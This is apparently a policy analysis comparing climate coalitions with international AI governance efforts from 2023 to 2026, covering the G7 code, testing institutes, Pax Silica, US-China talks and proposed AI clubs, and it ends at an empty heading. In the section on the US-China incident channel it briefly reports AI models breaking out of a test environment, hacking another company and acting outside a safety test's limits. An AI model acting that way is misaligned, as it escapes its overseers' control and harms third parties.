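Newer initiatives did not look better than older ones. Only a quarter of the 36 emission-cutting initiatives launched in 2021 had arrangements to monitor progress, compared with about half of the earlier ones, though some of the 2021 group may have added them later. Chan, Hale and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of orchestrated climate action from five years of summits*, studied 276 initiatives and found no improvement among those from more recent summits. The pandemic explains some of the weak results after 2019, since it stopped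 in-person training and building work. But Chan, Glass and colleagues (2025), who sampled 387 initiatives for *Ten Years of Global Climate Action*, found that measured performance had been flat since 2018.

This method is better at finding failures than successes. An initiative that produces nothing relevant almost certainly has no effect, but one that produces a lot may also have no effect. The first 28 projects that the Climate and Clean Air Coalition completed in its latest round led to 14 national plans, which would score well under this method whether or not anyone carried them out.

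Forner and Julien Díaz (2023), in *A review of intergovernmental cooperation on the mitigation of climate change*, looked only at initiatives that governments lead. They found 93 and rated how well each was designed to encourage action:

- 68% existed to share knowledge, and 26% had a collective goal. Only 6% committed individual countries to a policy or target.
- About 10% had a proper system for monitoring and evaluation. For 46%, they could find no reporting arrangements at all.
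- Only 9% included countries responsible for more than two-thirds of the emissions or other activity the initiative was meant to address.

Most of these groups are small, with a median of about 15 members, and the same rich countries join many of them. Britain belonged to 71 of the 93, while the median country belonged to eight.

The ratings help show what governments have been willing to agree to, but a good design does not guarantee good results. In *Phase-out clubs*, Koppenborg (2025) compared six coalitions that aim to end particular fuels, processes or technologies, and judged the Global Methane Pledge potentially the most effective. The pledge is easy to join, sets a deep target and covers a large share of emissions. But between 2020 and 2024, methane emissions fell in only one of the ten large members that Hoppe and Scheewel examined.

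### Estimating what they could achieve

A second group of studies estimates how much emissions would fall if initiatives met their goals. Some of the estimates from the late 2010s were very large. In *Correcting course*, Lui, Kuramochi and colleagues (2021) selected 17 major initiatives from a list of over 300 and estimated that they could cut global emissions in 2030 by 18 to 21 billion tonnes. That was about a third of the emissions expected under the national policies then in place, and enough to put the world on a path consistent with 2°C of warming.

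Lui and colleagues allowed for overlaps between initiatives, but they assumed that every initiative would fully meet its goals and that none would displace other climate action. But if a city cuts its emissions, the national government may decide that it can do less elsewhere. Cities, regions, companies and forestry initiatives accounted for well over half of the potential, so the estimate is of little use for judging coalitions of states.

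Kuramochi and colleagues (2022) tested 12 initiatives from around the Glasgow conference more strictly, using nationally determined contributions (NDCs) as the baseline and separating governments that had signed up from those that had not. *Staying on track* (Roelfsema, Dafnomilis and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer estimate for initiatives announced at COPs.

| Study | Who delivers | Baseline | Estimated cut |
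|---|---|---|---|
| Lui and colleagues | 17 initiatives in full | Current policies | 18–21 billion tonnes in 2030 |
| Kuramochi and colleagues | Every country in the world | NDCs | 11 billion tonnes in 2030 |
| Kuramochi and colleagues | Signatories only | NDCs | 5 billion tonnes in 2030 |
| Roelfsema and colleagues | Signatories only | Current policies | About 11% of global emissions |

The studies cover different initiatives, so the lower estimate does not mean that the potential shrank by three-quarters. The table shows how much of the potential depends on countries that have not joined. In the Glasgow study, these countries account for 6 of the 11 billion tonnes, and membership had barely changed in the year after the conference. The other 5 billion tonnes is what signatories promised beyond their NDCs. This is a reasonable upper limit on what the coalitions could add by 2030 with the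 members they had, but a poor forecast of what they will add.

### The Powering Past Coal Alliance

The strongest of the common methods compares members with non-members. The Powering Past Coal Alliance shows how this comparison can go wrong. Canada and Britain launched the alliance at the 2017 UN climate conference with 27 national, state and city governments. Members promise to build no new coal power stations without carbon capture and to close existing ones by 2030 in rich countries and by 2040 elsewhere. They now include 65 national governments, as well as regions, utilities and banks.

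Hoppe and Scheewel (2026), in *Powering Past Coal Alliance*, compared ten large members with ten large non-members that use a lot of coal. From 2017 to 2025, coal's share of electricity fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points a year in the members and 0.3 points in the others. Some of the individual figures, in percentage points a year:

| Country | Member | Actual change | Change needed to meet the alliance's deadline |
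|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes | −2.5 | −2.1 |
| Germany | Yes | −2.1 | −2.9 |
| South Korea | Yes | −1.8 | −3.5 |
| Britain | Yes | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Australia | No | −2.3 | −4.7 |
| China | No | −1.6 | −2.9 |
| India | No | −0.7 | −3.3 |
| Vietnam | No | +1.7 | −1.5 |

South Korea joined the Powering Past Coal Alliance only at the COP in November 2025, according to the alliance's *The international network that helps countries transition away from coal with confidence*, so nearly all of its decline came before it was a member. Leaving it out hardly changes the members' average, which at first sight suggests that the alliance works. The larger problem with crediting the alliance for the decline is which countries join.

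When the alliance began, its future members already tended to have effective governments and to use little coal. All 65 members together produce 11% of the world's coal power. Unger reports Koppenborg's finding that most members either had no coal power when they joined or were already far along in phasing it out. This is a selection effect, because countries are more likely to make a promise they find easy to keep. Hoppe and Scheewel acknowledge the problem in their *Methodological Annex* and warn that such comparisons cannot establish causation.

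Suppose ten countries join an alliance and promise to end coal power. Six have no coal plants, three are already closing theirs, and one sets a closing date because of the alliance. Ten years later, all ten have kept their promise, but the alliance has changed policy in only one.

Selection also affects estimates of the alliance's potential. A 2019 study by Jewell and colleagues, which Hoppe and Scheewel cite, counted only the emissions that members would avoid by closing plants early. Most of the members' plants were already old, so the total was low, at 1.6 billion tonnes over more than 30 years, about 0.05 billion a year. A 2024 study by Kuramochi and colleagues put the potential at 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2030. The alliance had grown by then, and the study assumed that all signatories would leave coal fast enough to reach net-zero emissions. The lower figure is closer to what the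 first members' promises added.

A better comparison would match each member with similar non-members. One method is a synthetic control, a weighted mix of outsiders that followed the same path as the member before it joined. For example, if 60% of country B plus 40% of country C closely tracked country A's coal share until 2017, the mix's share in 2025 is an estimate of what A's would have been without the alliance. If the mix is at 20% and A is at 15%, the estimated effect is a reduction of five percentage points. But this method cannot rule out that A's government joined because it was already about to close its coal plants. Outsiders that resemble countries like Britain are also hard to find, since most such countries have joined.

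Researchers can also trace how individual governments made their decisions. Hoppe and Scheewel did this for two members:

- **Germany** joined in 2019, after a national commission had recommended leaving coal by 2038. Parliament adopted that date a year later. Membership did not bring it forward, although it is eight years later than the alliance's deadline for rich countries.
- **Morocco** joined in 2023, when it got over 60% of its electricity from coal and had no date for ending it. Two years later it promised to stop by 2040 if it received enough foreign support. Experts attribute the promise directly to its membership.

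Morocco is the best evidence that the alliance has changed a government's plans, but it had already promised in 2021 to build no new coal plants, and its 2040 date for leaving coal is conditional. New Zealand and Norway, also members, do not mention leaving coal in their latest climate pledges (NDCs).

The alliance would add more by recruiting countries that depend on coal, but they are the hardest to recruit. Görlach and Fuentes Hutfilter (2021), in *Options for multilateral initiatives to close the global 2030 climate ambition*, noted that energy initiatives keep bringing together the same "usual suspects". They rated the chances of success for an alliance designed for everyone else as low.

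### No strict club to study

None of these methods can show how well a climate club with penalties works, because there is none to study. Unger's review found no existing club with tariffs or binding sanctions, though Unger treats the EU's border charge as a domestic policy. Most of the 136 publications in the review discuss hypothetical clubs, and only a few study real ones in depth.

Unger points out that existing coalitions left out the main instruments of the clubs in economic models, so it is hardly surprising that they fall short of the theory. Their poor record is therefore weak evidence against such clubs, but it does count against expecting a voluntary coalition to achieve the results the models predict. Unger searched for the phrase "climate club", so the review may have missed research that uses other names.

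### What the UN keeps track of

The UN gathers voluntary initiatives under its Global Climate Action Agenda. At COP30 in 2025, governments reorganised it around the global stocktake, the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement, according to C2ES's *COP30 Mitigation Ambition Reflections* (2026). The new structure makes it easier to see which goal each initiative serves, but not what each has achieved. *From Agenda to Action* (2026), by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, finds that the agenda still lacks the numerical indicators needed to assess progress.

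PBL proposes indicators such as the share of low-carbon sources in the world's energy supply. These would show whether the problem is getting smaller, but not which initiative, if any, had helped. The UN Environment Programme's projections for methane have the same limitation.

Reporting is also uneven. C2ES, an American think tank, says the coal alliance still reports to the UN agenda, unlike many other initiatives. In a submission to the UN, the research groups ACHIEVE, BioCAM4 and CAMDA (2025) recommended robust reporting and phasing out initiatives that underperform. That would make the agenda more credible, but researchers would have to keep the discontinued initiatives in their data. Otherwise, average performance would appear to improve only because the worst performers had been removed.

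### Effects these methods can miss

Defenders of these coalitions argue that their main effects are on norms and learning. Hoppe and Scheewel themselves conclude that the coal alliance has played a significant role in making it normal for governments to set a date for leaving coal. If a new norm spreads to countries outside the alliance, comparing members with non-members will understate the alliance's effect. For example, if the alliance caused coal use to fall by ten points in both groups, the comparison would show no difference.

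This serious objection also applies to learning. An official who learns a better way to plan a power grid at a coalition meeting may use it in a policy years later without mentioning the coalition. Unger adds that existing clubs draw attention to subjects that the UN talks neglect.

But people can also use the argument to excuse any coalition with disappointing results, so its defenders should say what evidence would count against it. If the alliance spread the norm, governments should start setting closing dates soon after dealing with it, including where coal is still the cheap option, and officials' accounts and internal documents should show that it influenced them. Morocco partly meets this test. The alliance also claims that it helped end new coal projects in Latin America, based on a promise Honduras made when joining. That claim needs the same scrutiny, because falling solar and wind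 power prices were also pushing governments away from new coal.

According to TUM's *Conceptualizing and Understanding Climate Clubs*, Koppenborg's university is now collecting data on 41 normative clubs. The data may allow a better test. The norm against coal has not yet reached China and India, the two largest users, where it would matter most. Neither country has a plan to stop using coal.

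## Small groups of states working on AI, 2023 to 2026

No group of governments has yet agreed on binding international rules for frontier AI. The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable models, but it is the law of a single union. Governments otherwise work together on AI only through voluntary groups and talks, and the main ones began after 2022. Three deal with safety: a G7 code for AI companies, a network of government institutes that test models, and talks between the United States and China. The American-led Pax Silica, which has been the busiest in 2026, deals with supply chains.

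| Group | Members | Main promise | What outsiders lose | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 countries and the EU, plus a wider circle of supporters | AI developers will look for serious risks and reduce them | Nothing | Nobody; companies report on themselves |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | To develop common ways of testing advanced AI | A part in joint tests | Members test models, but have no rules to enforce |
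| Pax Silica | 24 members by June 2026 | To protect AI supply chains | Faster shipping and help with buying American technology, once these exist | Nobody |
| US–China talks | Two | To set up a channel for AI incidents | Nothing | Nobody |

### The G7's code for AI developers

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. That October it published 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code recommends that they test their systems for serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and reduce any risks they find. It also recommends protecting models from theft and sharing information about incidents. It sets no measurable level of danger at which a developer has to stop.

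The code is addressed to companies, and governments that endorse it do not promise to enforce it. In 2024 Japan formed a "friends group" for supporters outside the G7. About 50 countries joined, taking on no commitments beyond those of the G7 members.

In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme in which companies fill in a questionnaire about how they find risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations had published reports by that April, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nobody audits the answers, and a company that never responds faces no penalty. The G20's self-reports on fossil fuel subsidies had a similar weakness, because nobody could correct them. The OECD reports still have some use, because employees, journalists and regulators can compare what a company says with what it does.

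### The institutes that test models

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Several other governments followed, and in November 2024 ten members formed an international network: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China signed the declaration at Bletchley Park but does not belong to the network.

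The institutes want to agree on how to test a model, because small differences in method can change the result. Suppose a model correctly answers 60 out of 100 questions on dangerous chemistry when it gets one attempt at each, and 80 when it gets five. If governments treat 70 as a warning level, it passes in a country that allows one attempt and fails in a country that allows five. In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and found that minor choices of this kind did affect the results.

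Government scientists in the network examine the models themselves, which is the closest any of the four groups comes to verification. But the network cannot require a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. Those powers, where they exist, come from national law or from agreements between an institute and a company.

The network and two of its member institutes have also dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name fairly describes the network's work, because its members produce methods of measurement and have never tried to write rules.

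### Pax Silica before the San Francisco Declaration

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a few other governments. Its members seem to have been chosen for what they can supply. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026), Australia has minerals, Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and money to invest. The Netherlands and Taiwan at first took part without signing. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips.

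The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is a statement of intent. Members want to reduce "excessive dependencies", invest together and cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technology. They will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the whole range of AI technology. The declaration includes frontier models as one part of the supply chain, alongside minerals and energy. It calls trustworthy AI systems essential to security but sets no standard for them.

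NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reprinted a version of the declaration that includes a sentence about President Trump's call for American leadership in economic diplomacy. A copy published by the Lithuanian government omits that sentence, perhaps to make the declaration easier for other governments to sign.

Pax Silica had grown to 24 members by June 2026 and now included the Netherlands, Germany, India and the EU, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. At a summit in Washington that month, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He also called the coalition "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's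 *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed a more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes two kinds of asset that the signatories agreed to protect:

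- **Sensitive technologies**, including software, materials, components and know-how, if theft or transfer to a hostile actor could bring that actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage.
- **Critical infrastructure**, such as ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that manage them.

They also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The State Department called the result a "working partnership with a common baseline". The text calls for stronger enforcement only of each country's own policies, so no common body can find a signatory in breach.

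The declaration on opportunity had 35 signatory countries, Pax Silica had 24 members, and ten countries signed the text about protecting technology. The smaller number of signatories to the last may reflect reluctance to take on firmer commitments, but it was signed at a "founders retreat", so perhaps not every country was invited. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, according to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026).

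Much of the funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times could not establish in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent.

### What a country loses by staying out of Pax Silica

Pax Silica has the beginnings of club benefits. Members are due to get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, and the Pax Pass scheme would speed their shipments of AI equipment through Panama. In August the State Department invited bids for up to $50 million to build a cargo-checking system there, which would verify what is in a container but not how anyone uses the chips. By mid-November there was no public confirmation that anyone had won the contract.

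The larger penalty for outsiders could be losing access to the technology itself. A senior American diplomat said in June that advanced chips and AI infrastructure must stay with trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). But the United States excludes outsiders through its own export controls, which it can change alone, and the founding declaration does not guarantee members an export licence.

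That same month, the Commerce Department made Anthropic disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national", The National reported. That wording made no exception for citizens of Pax Silica countries. Asked about it, a State Department representative said that protecting critical technology was compatible with American dominance and that the coalition was "built exactly on that understanding". A partner government might reasonably conclude that, whatever it has signed, its access depends on Washington's judgement at the time.

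Pax Silica's stated commitments therefore cover access to AI technology but, unlike rules on frontier risk, don't limit what anyone may build with it. A company in a member country could train a dangerous model on chips from trusted suppliers without breaching those commitments. The working group on security and resilience might eventually take up such risks, but its announced purpose is to protect the supply chain. The Atlantic Council argues that even a coalition devoted to innovation needs common standards, partly because members' products have to be acceptable in one another's markets.

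### China's objection and its own proposals

The San Francisco Declaration does not name China, but Chinese officials took it as aimed at their country. On 16 November foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles or draw ideological lines. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, added that separate supply chains would raise costs and slow development. It also quoted a Spanish think tank's judgement from January that the original Pax Silica text had no way of being implemented.

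China has instead proposed bodies with wider membership. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, called for equal participation by all countries. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

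These proposals suit China's interests, since an open organisation would give it partners and make it harder to isolate. China also uses supply chains as leverage itself, and restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs. But governments without frontier AI companies have their own reasons to share China's objection to rules written by a few others. Many middle powers are avoiding the choice by "joining everything", according to a think-tank report that the same newspaper cites.

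### Trump's opposition to global rules

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

Trump has also rejected calls to slow frontier development, writing on social media that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). Yet his administration reviews advanced models before release under a nominally voluntary scheme. He seems to object less to government control of AI than to sharing that control with other countries. This leaves room for narrow deals with China.

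### The incident channel agreed in September

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start talks on AI between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). It also reported that officials planned a first session for September. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither government's summary of the Beijing meeting explicitly mentioned their rivalry over technology.

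The firmest result came from the Washington summit. On 26 September, the US and Chinese governments issued statements saying they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which described the one-page Chinese statement as light on detail. Earlier, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had reported "no specific new AI developments", and Trump had said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", according to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

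Such a channel could let one government explain an AI incident to another quickly enough to prevent retaliation. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot was later found acting outside the limits of a safety test. If an American model got into a Chinese power company's network in the same way, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and might take it for an attack.

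The channel would work only if the AI company noticed the incident and told its government, and that government then chose to tell the other. The published accounts do not include a definition of an incident or a deadline for governments to report one. The channel also would not limit the systems either country builds.

The White House said Trump and Xi had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mao Ning was still calling it artificial intelligence in November.

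### What was reported from Shenzhen

The leaders met again on 19 November at a Pacific summit in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Without an official text, there is no way to tell whether "minimum guardrails" means a ban on certain systems, another round of talks, or something in between.

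The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding on military AI in a television interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second rule is looser, because a drone could choose a single target by itself as long as a person had ordered the wider operation. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

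The idea has a precedent from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would also cover conventional operations, but it rests on one side's account of a conversation.

The only joint text from Shenzhen that has been published in full, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue scheduled for November took place.

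On 16 November, the day after the San Francisco Declaration, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that this had nothing to do with the military understanding. Competition and the military understanding can coexist, but China seems unlikely to accept inspections of its AI companies by a government that is openly trying to hold them back.

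Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists the meeting as the next step in a fragile rapprochement. Officials have described tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.

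## Proposals for an AI club, tested against the climate record

No group that governments have formed on AI limits what anyone may build. Researchers and the head of one AI company have proposed coalitions that would set such limits or give their members more control over frontier AI.

| Proposal | Who would start it | What outsiders would lose | Nearest climate case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Willing states, perhaps only a few | Sales of goods that involve AI, and possibly chips | EU carbon border charge |
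| Secure Chips Agreement | States that already control chip exports | Advanced AI chips | Nordhaus's club |
| Coalition of democracies | The United States and its allies | Chips, chipmaking equipment and joint defence | European and American steel talks |
| Halt on superintelligence | The United States and China | Chips, and normal trade if members impose sanctions | Major Economies Forum |
| Middle-power partnership | Mid-sized economies, many of them European | A share in a jointly built model | Ministerial on Climate Action |

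### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each one to regulate its own companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling specialised chips to such countries.

Governments are usually tempted to leave sanctions to others, but under this plan a country might have to enforce the bans to keep its own certificate. Trager and colleagues point out that governments could then stop enforcing the rules only by acting together, because any country that stopped alone would lose its market access.

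The EU's carbon border charge also uses domestic law to set conditions on imports. It has given Turkey more reason to act than it has given China, which sells the EU very little of its steel. An AI import ban could have a much larger effect, because if most manufacturers come to use AI, the ban could cover most of what an uncertified country exports. That would give the country a strong reason to get certified, but also to retaliate.

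Enforcement would be harder for AI than for steel. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. Importers of natural gas already struggle to show the EU which wells their gas came from. A manufacturer could also use a certified model for its exports and an uncertified one for everything else, much as steelmakers can send their cleanest products to Europe.

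It would also take time. The EU announced its charge in 2019, and importers will make their first payments in 2027.

### Restricting chips

Chips are easier to trace than AI hidden in a supply chain. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency to check whether each country properly regulates its frontier developers. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that passed could import the most advanced AI chips. The proposal is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments would first give every advanced chip a unique number and record who owns it, and would later carry out random audits.

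This proposal is closest to Nordhaus's club, for which the only evidence comes from models. In Bourany's model, the holdouts were mostly large fuel exporters, which the tariff could hardly hurt. The equivalent holdout from a chip agreement would be a country that can make its own chips.

Few countries can do that today. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear-related equipment under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if developers learned to train powerful models with far less computing power or across many small sites.

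A fixed limit on chips gets looser as software improves. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a model that takes 1,000 chips to train today would take 125 in three years. Climate clubs don't have this problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage however it was made.

### A coalition of democracies

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend each other against AI attacks and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with countries that already share these values and later admit others that meet its standards.

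This proposal combines safety with competition against China. The steel talks between Europe and the United States had a similar double purpose and failed largely because the United States would not make its own mills pay for their carbon emissions. An AI coalition could stall the same way if its members agreed to keep chips from China but would not block any of their own companies' models.

Amodei's plan partly addresses this, because it also calls for a US law requiring outside testing of powerful models and letting the government block dangerous ones. If Congress passed such a law first, the coalition would have rules to coordinate. Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors, but the testing rules would apply to Anthropic too.

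Amodei has since given China a larger place in the plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) recommends putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating among democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

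### A halt led by the United States and China

A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, wants exactly such a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, fear that AI much smarter than humans would escape human control and could cause human extinction. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. Its main rules are:

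- Nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.
- Governments ban research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

The limit is strict, at about a quarter of the computing used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Other proposals set their main thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The highest is 10,000 times the lowest, so even people who want a treaty disagree widely about which models it should cover.

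The Major Economies Forum also relied on bringing the largest economies together. Its leaders never agreed on how to divide emission cuts, and it lapsed when the White House stopped calling meetings. A halt lasting decades would have to survive many changes of government. The United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice without penalty, so an AI agreement would need to impose serious consequences for leaving.

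Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for a halt does not exist yet. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay on what AI safety can learn from climate policy, gives a reason not to dismiss China. Many climate advocates saw China as obstructive, partly because of its role at the Copenhagen summit, but it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. This is only weak evidence that China would agree to a halt, because Chinese companies can make money by selling solar panels, while a halt would cost Chinese AI companies money.

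### A partnership of middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by Oxford, proposes that mid-sized economies build a frontier model together. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. Other countries can either depend on foreign systems, which suppliers may restrict or cut off, or use less AI and fall behind.

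Training a model costs the same no matter how many countries use it, so it makes sense for them to share the cost. The members would also pool data and try to attract researchers. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

The closest climate parallel to an AI partnership is the Ministerial on Climate Action, which has outlasted the Major Economies Forum but produced few tangible results. Members of an AI partnership would have more reason to contribute, because they would own something at the end. But they would need to agree on who pays before starting, whereas donors at Copenhagen promised $100 billion a year without agreeing on this.

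The partnership is mainly a plan for building AI, and it might not make the world safer. Abecassis and colleagues argue that it would give members more influence over global rules and could let them specialise in reliable systems. It would also add another frontier developer, which could have accidents and might cut corners to catch up.

### When a state would join

Most of these coalitions rely on outsiders losing something. A state that weighs only its own interests will join if complying costs it less than exclusion would. The cost of complying should be net of any safety the state gains by joining:

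join if C − S < L

C is the cost of compliance, such as slower AI development and the risk that inspectors learn secrets. S is the value to the state of the danger that its own compliance removes. L is the expected loss from exclusion, which depends on three things:

L = p × (1 − r) × V

V is the value of what the coalition withholds, r is the share the state can replace by itself or buy elsewhere, and p is the chance that members enforce the exclusion.

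This example uses two imaginary states, one that imports nearly all its advanced chips and one that makes most of its own. The figures are invented, and sums are in billions of dollars a year. We first assume that neither government thinks joining would make it safer, so S is zero.

| | Chip importer | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what the coalition withholds (V) | 20 | 60 |
| Share the state can replace (r) | 10% | 80% |
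| Chance of enforcement (p) | 80% | 80% |
| Expected loss from exclusion (L) | 14.4 | 9.6 |
| Cost of compliance (C) | 6 | 40 |
| Does it join? | Yes | No |

The chip-making country would lose more by complying because it has its own frontier developers, and exclusion would hurt it less because it can replace most of the chips. Even if enforcement were certain, it would join only if it could replace less than a third of the chips the coalition withheld. So the penalty works best on the countries least likely to build a dangerous system.

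The penalty may also weaken over time, because the threat of exclusion gives the importer a reason to look for other suppliers. If it found them for 70% of its chips, its loss from exclusion would fall to $4.8 billion and it would be better off leaving.

Suppose the chip maker's government believes that an uncontrolled AI system could do $1 trillion of damage to its country, and that joining would lower the chance of this by four percentage points a year. S is then $40 billion, which covers the cost of compliance, so the government would join even without a penalty. If joining lowered the chance by only one point, S would be $10 billion and the government would stay out.

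A coalition that wants China to join may therefore achieve more by convincing the Chinese government of the danger than by withholding chips. Withholding chips can also make persuasion harder, because a government that cannot buy them may suspect that the safety rules are another attempt to hold it back.

### How much a partial coalition achieves

Emissions add up, so if countries with 60% of the world's emissions halve theirs and nobody else changes, global emissions fall by 30%. Some harms from AI work similarly. If half of all AI companies stopped their models from helping with fraud, there would probably be less fraud, although some criminals would switch to the other half.

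A single developer outside the coalition could be enough to cause the worst disasters. How much this matters depends on what one expects to go wrong. Suppose ten frontier developers each have an independent 5% chance per year of causing a global disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a coalition makes eight of the developers completely safe, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, so the partial coalition removes most of the danger.

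Suppose instead that disaster is certain once anyone builds a powerful enough system, and that all ten are trying to build one. Stopping eight of them only delays the disaster until one of the other two succeeds. This is closer to how Scher and colleagues see the problem. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

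Amodei is more hopeful about what developers could do with a delay, and thinks an extra year or two of work on making models safe could greatly reduce the risk. People who expect this work to take two years may think a coalition without global reach is worth having, but those who expect it to take decades will think such a coalition is close to useless.

A coalition's share of global activity can therefore be misleading. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States and the EU together have about 80% of the world's AI computing capacity. A climate coalition with that share of emissions would cover most of the problem, but an AI coalition with that share of computing capacity would still leave out China's developers, the closest rivals to the American ones.

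### Whether outsiders would accept the rules

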